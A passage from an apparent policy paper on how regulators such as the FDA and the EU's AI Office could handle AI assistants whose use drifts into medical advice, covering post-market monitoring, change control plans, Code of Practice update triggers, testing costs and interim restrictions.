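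The paper's most important question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The company could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for falling performance. The Innolitics article, whose author proposed this exchange to the agency in 2024, argues that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of people, and can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy with a financial interest in the outcome, but its point about open-ended products is sound.

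Replacing a test before launch with checks afterward shifts risk from the company to its first users. Suppose the office assistant launches without a medical test, and doctors then check 100 of its 5,000 health answers a day. After 30 days they have checked 3,000, enough to measure a 1% rate of seriously wrong answers to within about 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, the assistant has by then given about 1,500 seriously wrong answers.

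A limited launch would be much safer. If only a tenth of users had access at first, the assistant would give 500 health answers a day, and doctors could still check 100 of them. The provider would get the same evidence in the same time, with 150 seriously wrong answers instead of 1,500. Exposing users to these errors to gather evidence is easiest to justify when the provider starts small, doctors do the checks, and users know that testing is continuing.

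Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is cautious about whether the FDA would do this in practice. Earlier guidance allowed the agency to authorise some devices while questions about effectiveness remained, if later data could answer them, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### Pre-agreed change plans

A company can already get some future changes authorised in advance through what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. Its application describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. According to Covington, the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

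Language models make these plans harder to write because another company may control the model. If the developer updates the model, the device changes without any decision by its maker. The FDA has asked how makers should notice and respond to such updates. Makers could require advance notice in their contracts, keep using a fixed version, or rerun their tests every night. Another open question, listed by Digital Health Insights, is what should happen when nobody can fully specify future changes during testing.

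These plans cover changes to the product, so use drift alone wouldn't activate one. FDA guidance also generally expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn an office tool into a medical one. A provider could still borrow the idea. For example, the office assistant's provider could commit to running a medical test once the health share reached 0.75%, and to imposing specific restrictions if the assistant failed or the test took longer than two months. Without such commitments, the provider can ignore the measurement that a trigger produces.

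### Update triggers in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU already has a written trigger based on use. Developers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable.

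Developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One listed example is a material change, past or expected, in how people use the model or build it into AI systems. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by other people, so a change can count even if the developer didn't plan or approve it. An update requires a new risk assessment, although the developer can reuse parts that are still appropriate. Other grounds include new capabilities, serious incidents and evidence that earlier tests don't reflect real conditions.

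The Code also requires developers to name in advance the foreseeable conditions that would make their explanation no longer hold. If the Code covered the office assistant's risks, a health share of 1% would be one such condition.

The deadlines are looser when use changes than when the model changes. A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish the assessment before releasing the change, but it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware that users have changed what they do with the model. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. A developer could therefore skip the regular update for an unchanged model whose mix of users had become very different, and only the general trigger would apply.

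The greatest limitation is that the Code covers only systemic risks. It names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others, including risks to public health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market. Ordinary medical and legal errors don't fit this definition well, since weaker models make them too, often more frequently. The Code's drafters also expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The office assistant's provider would not be one of them if it only bought access to another company's model.

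The AI Office could still learn about a medical answer that was involved in a death. Developers who sign the Code must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. These reports could reveal a dangerous new use, but only after someone had been hurt.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the law behind the Code since August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and require changes. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with technical discussions.

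### Who should pay, and who should check?

A large provider could afford a targeted re-assessment. Doctors would have to check about 6,000 health answers to measure a 1% error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. At five minutes per answer and $150 an hour, this would take 500 hours and cost $75,000. A clinic with 1,000 patient conversations a day might struggle to pay for the same test.

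The party that decided on the new use should normally pay for the new assessment. If a clinic turns the office assistant into a symptom checker, the clinic should pay to test it for medical use. If health questions become a larger share of use because thousands of employees each ask one occasionally, nobody has decided on a new use, so the provider should pay. It earns money from the extra use and can spread the cost across its customers. Shared test sets would reduce the cost for smaller companies, although scores become less reliable if developers train on the test questions.

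A provider that pays for a test shouldn't control the result. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run benchmarks and maintain the test data, and whether clinicians and hospitals should share the monitoring. Any judges, including language models, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. A regulator could go further by choosing the evaluator and charging the provider for the test.

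The EU Code offers two precedents, although both concern systemic risks. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to their models and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. Large developers are presumed to meet the Code's rules on internal responsibility if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of roles as the part of the Code's commitment on responsibility that most needs clarification. An office assistant's provider would face the same conflict of interest if the manager who wanted more users also decided whether the health share had reached the trigger.

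### What happens to existing users in the meantime?

Use has already drifted by the time an assessment starts, so someone has to decide what existing users can do until it ends. In the fastest scenario above, the health share rises from 1.5% to 2% during the two-month assessment. If the provider changes nothing, the assistant gives about 10,500 harmful answers in that time. Switching off all health answers would prevent these but also withhold about a million correct ones.

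Temporary restrictions would usually be better than either extreme. The provider could make the assistant ask more questions, send flagged conversations to a stronger model and stop recommending doses, while still directing people to emergency care. It could also stop new clinics from connecting, which would slow the rise in health use without taking anything away from current users.

Business customers need warning, because a clinic that relies on the assistant can't replace it immediately and its patients may not know which company's model they are using. The provider should tell these customers what has changed, which uses it is testing and when the restrictions will end or become permanent. The assessment needs a fixed end date, because without one users could be left with an untested product for months, or with restrictions that nobody reviews.
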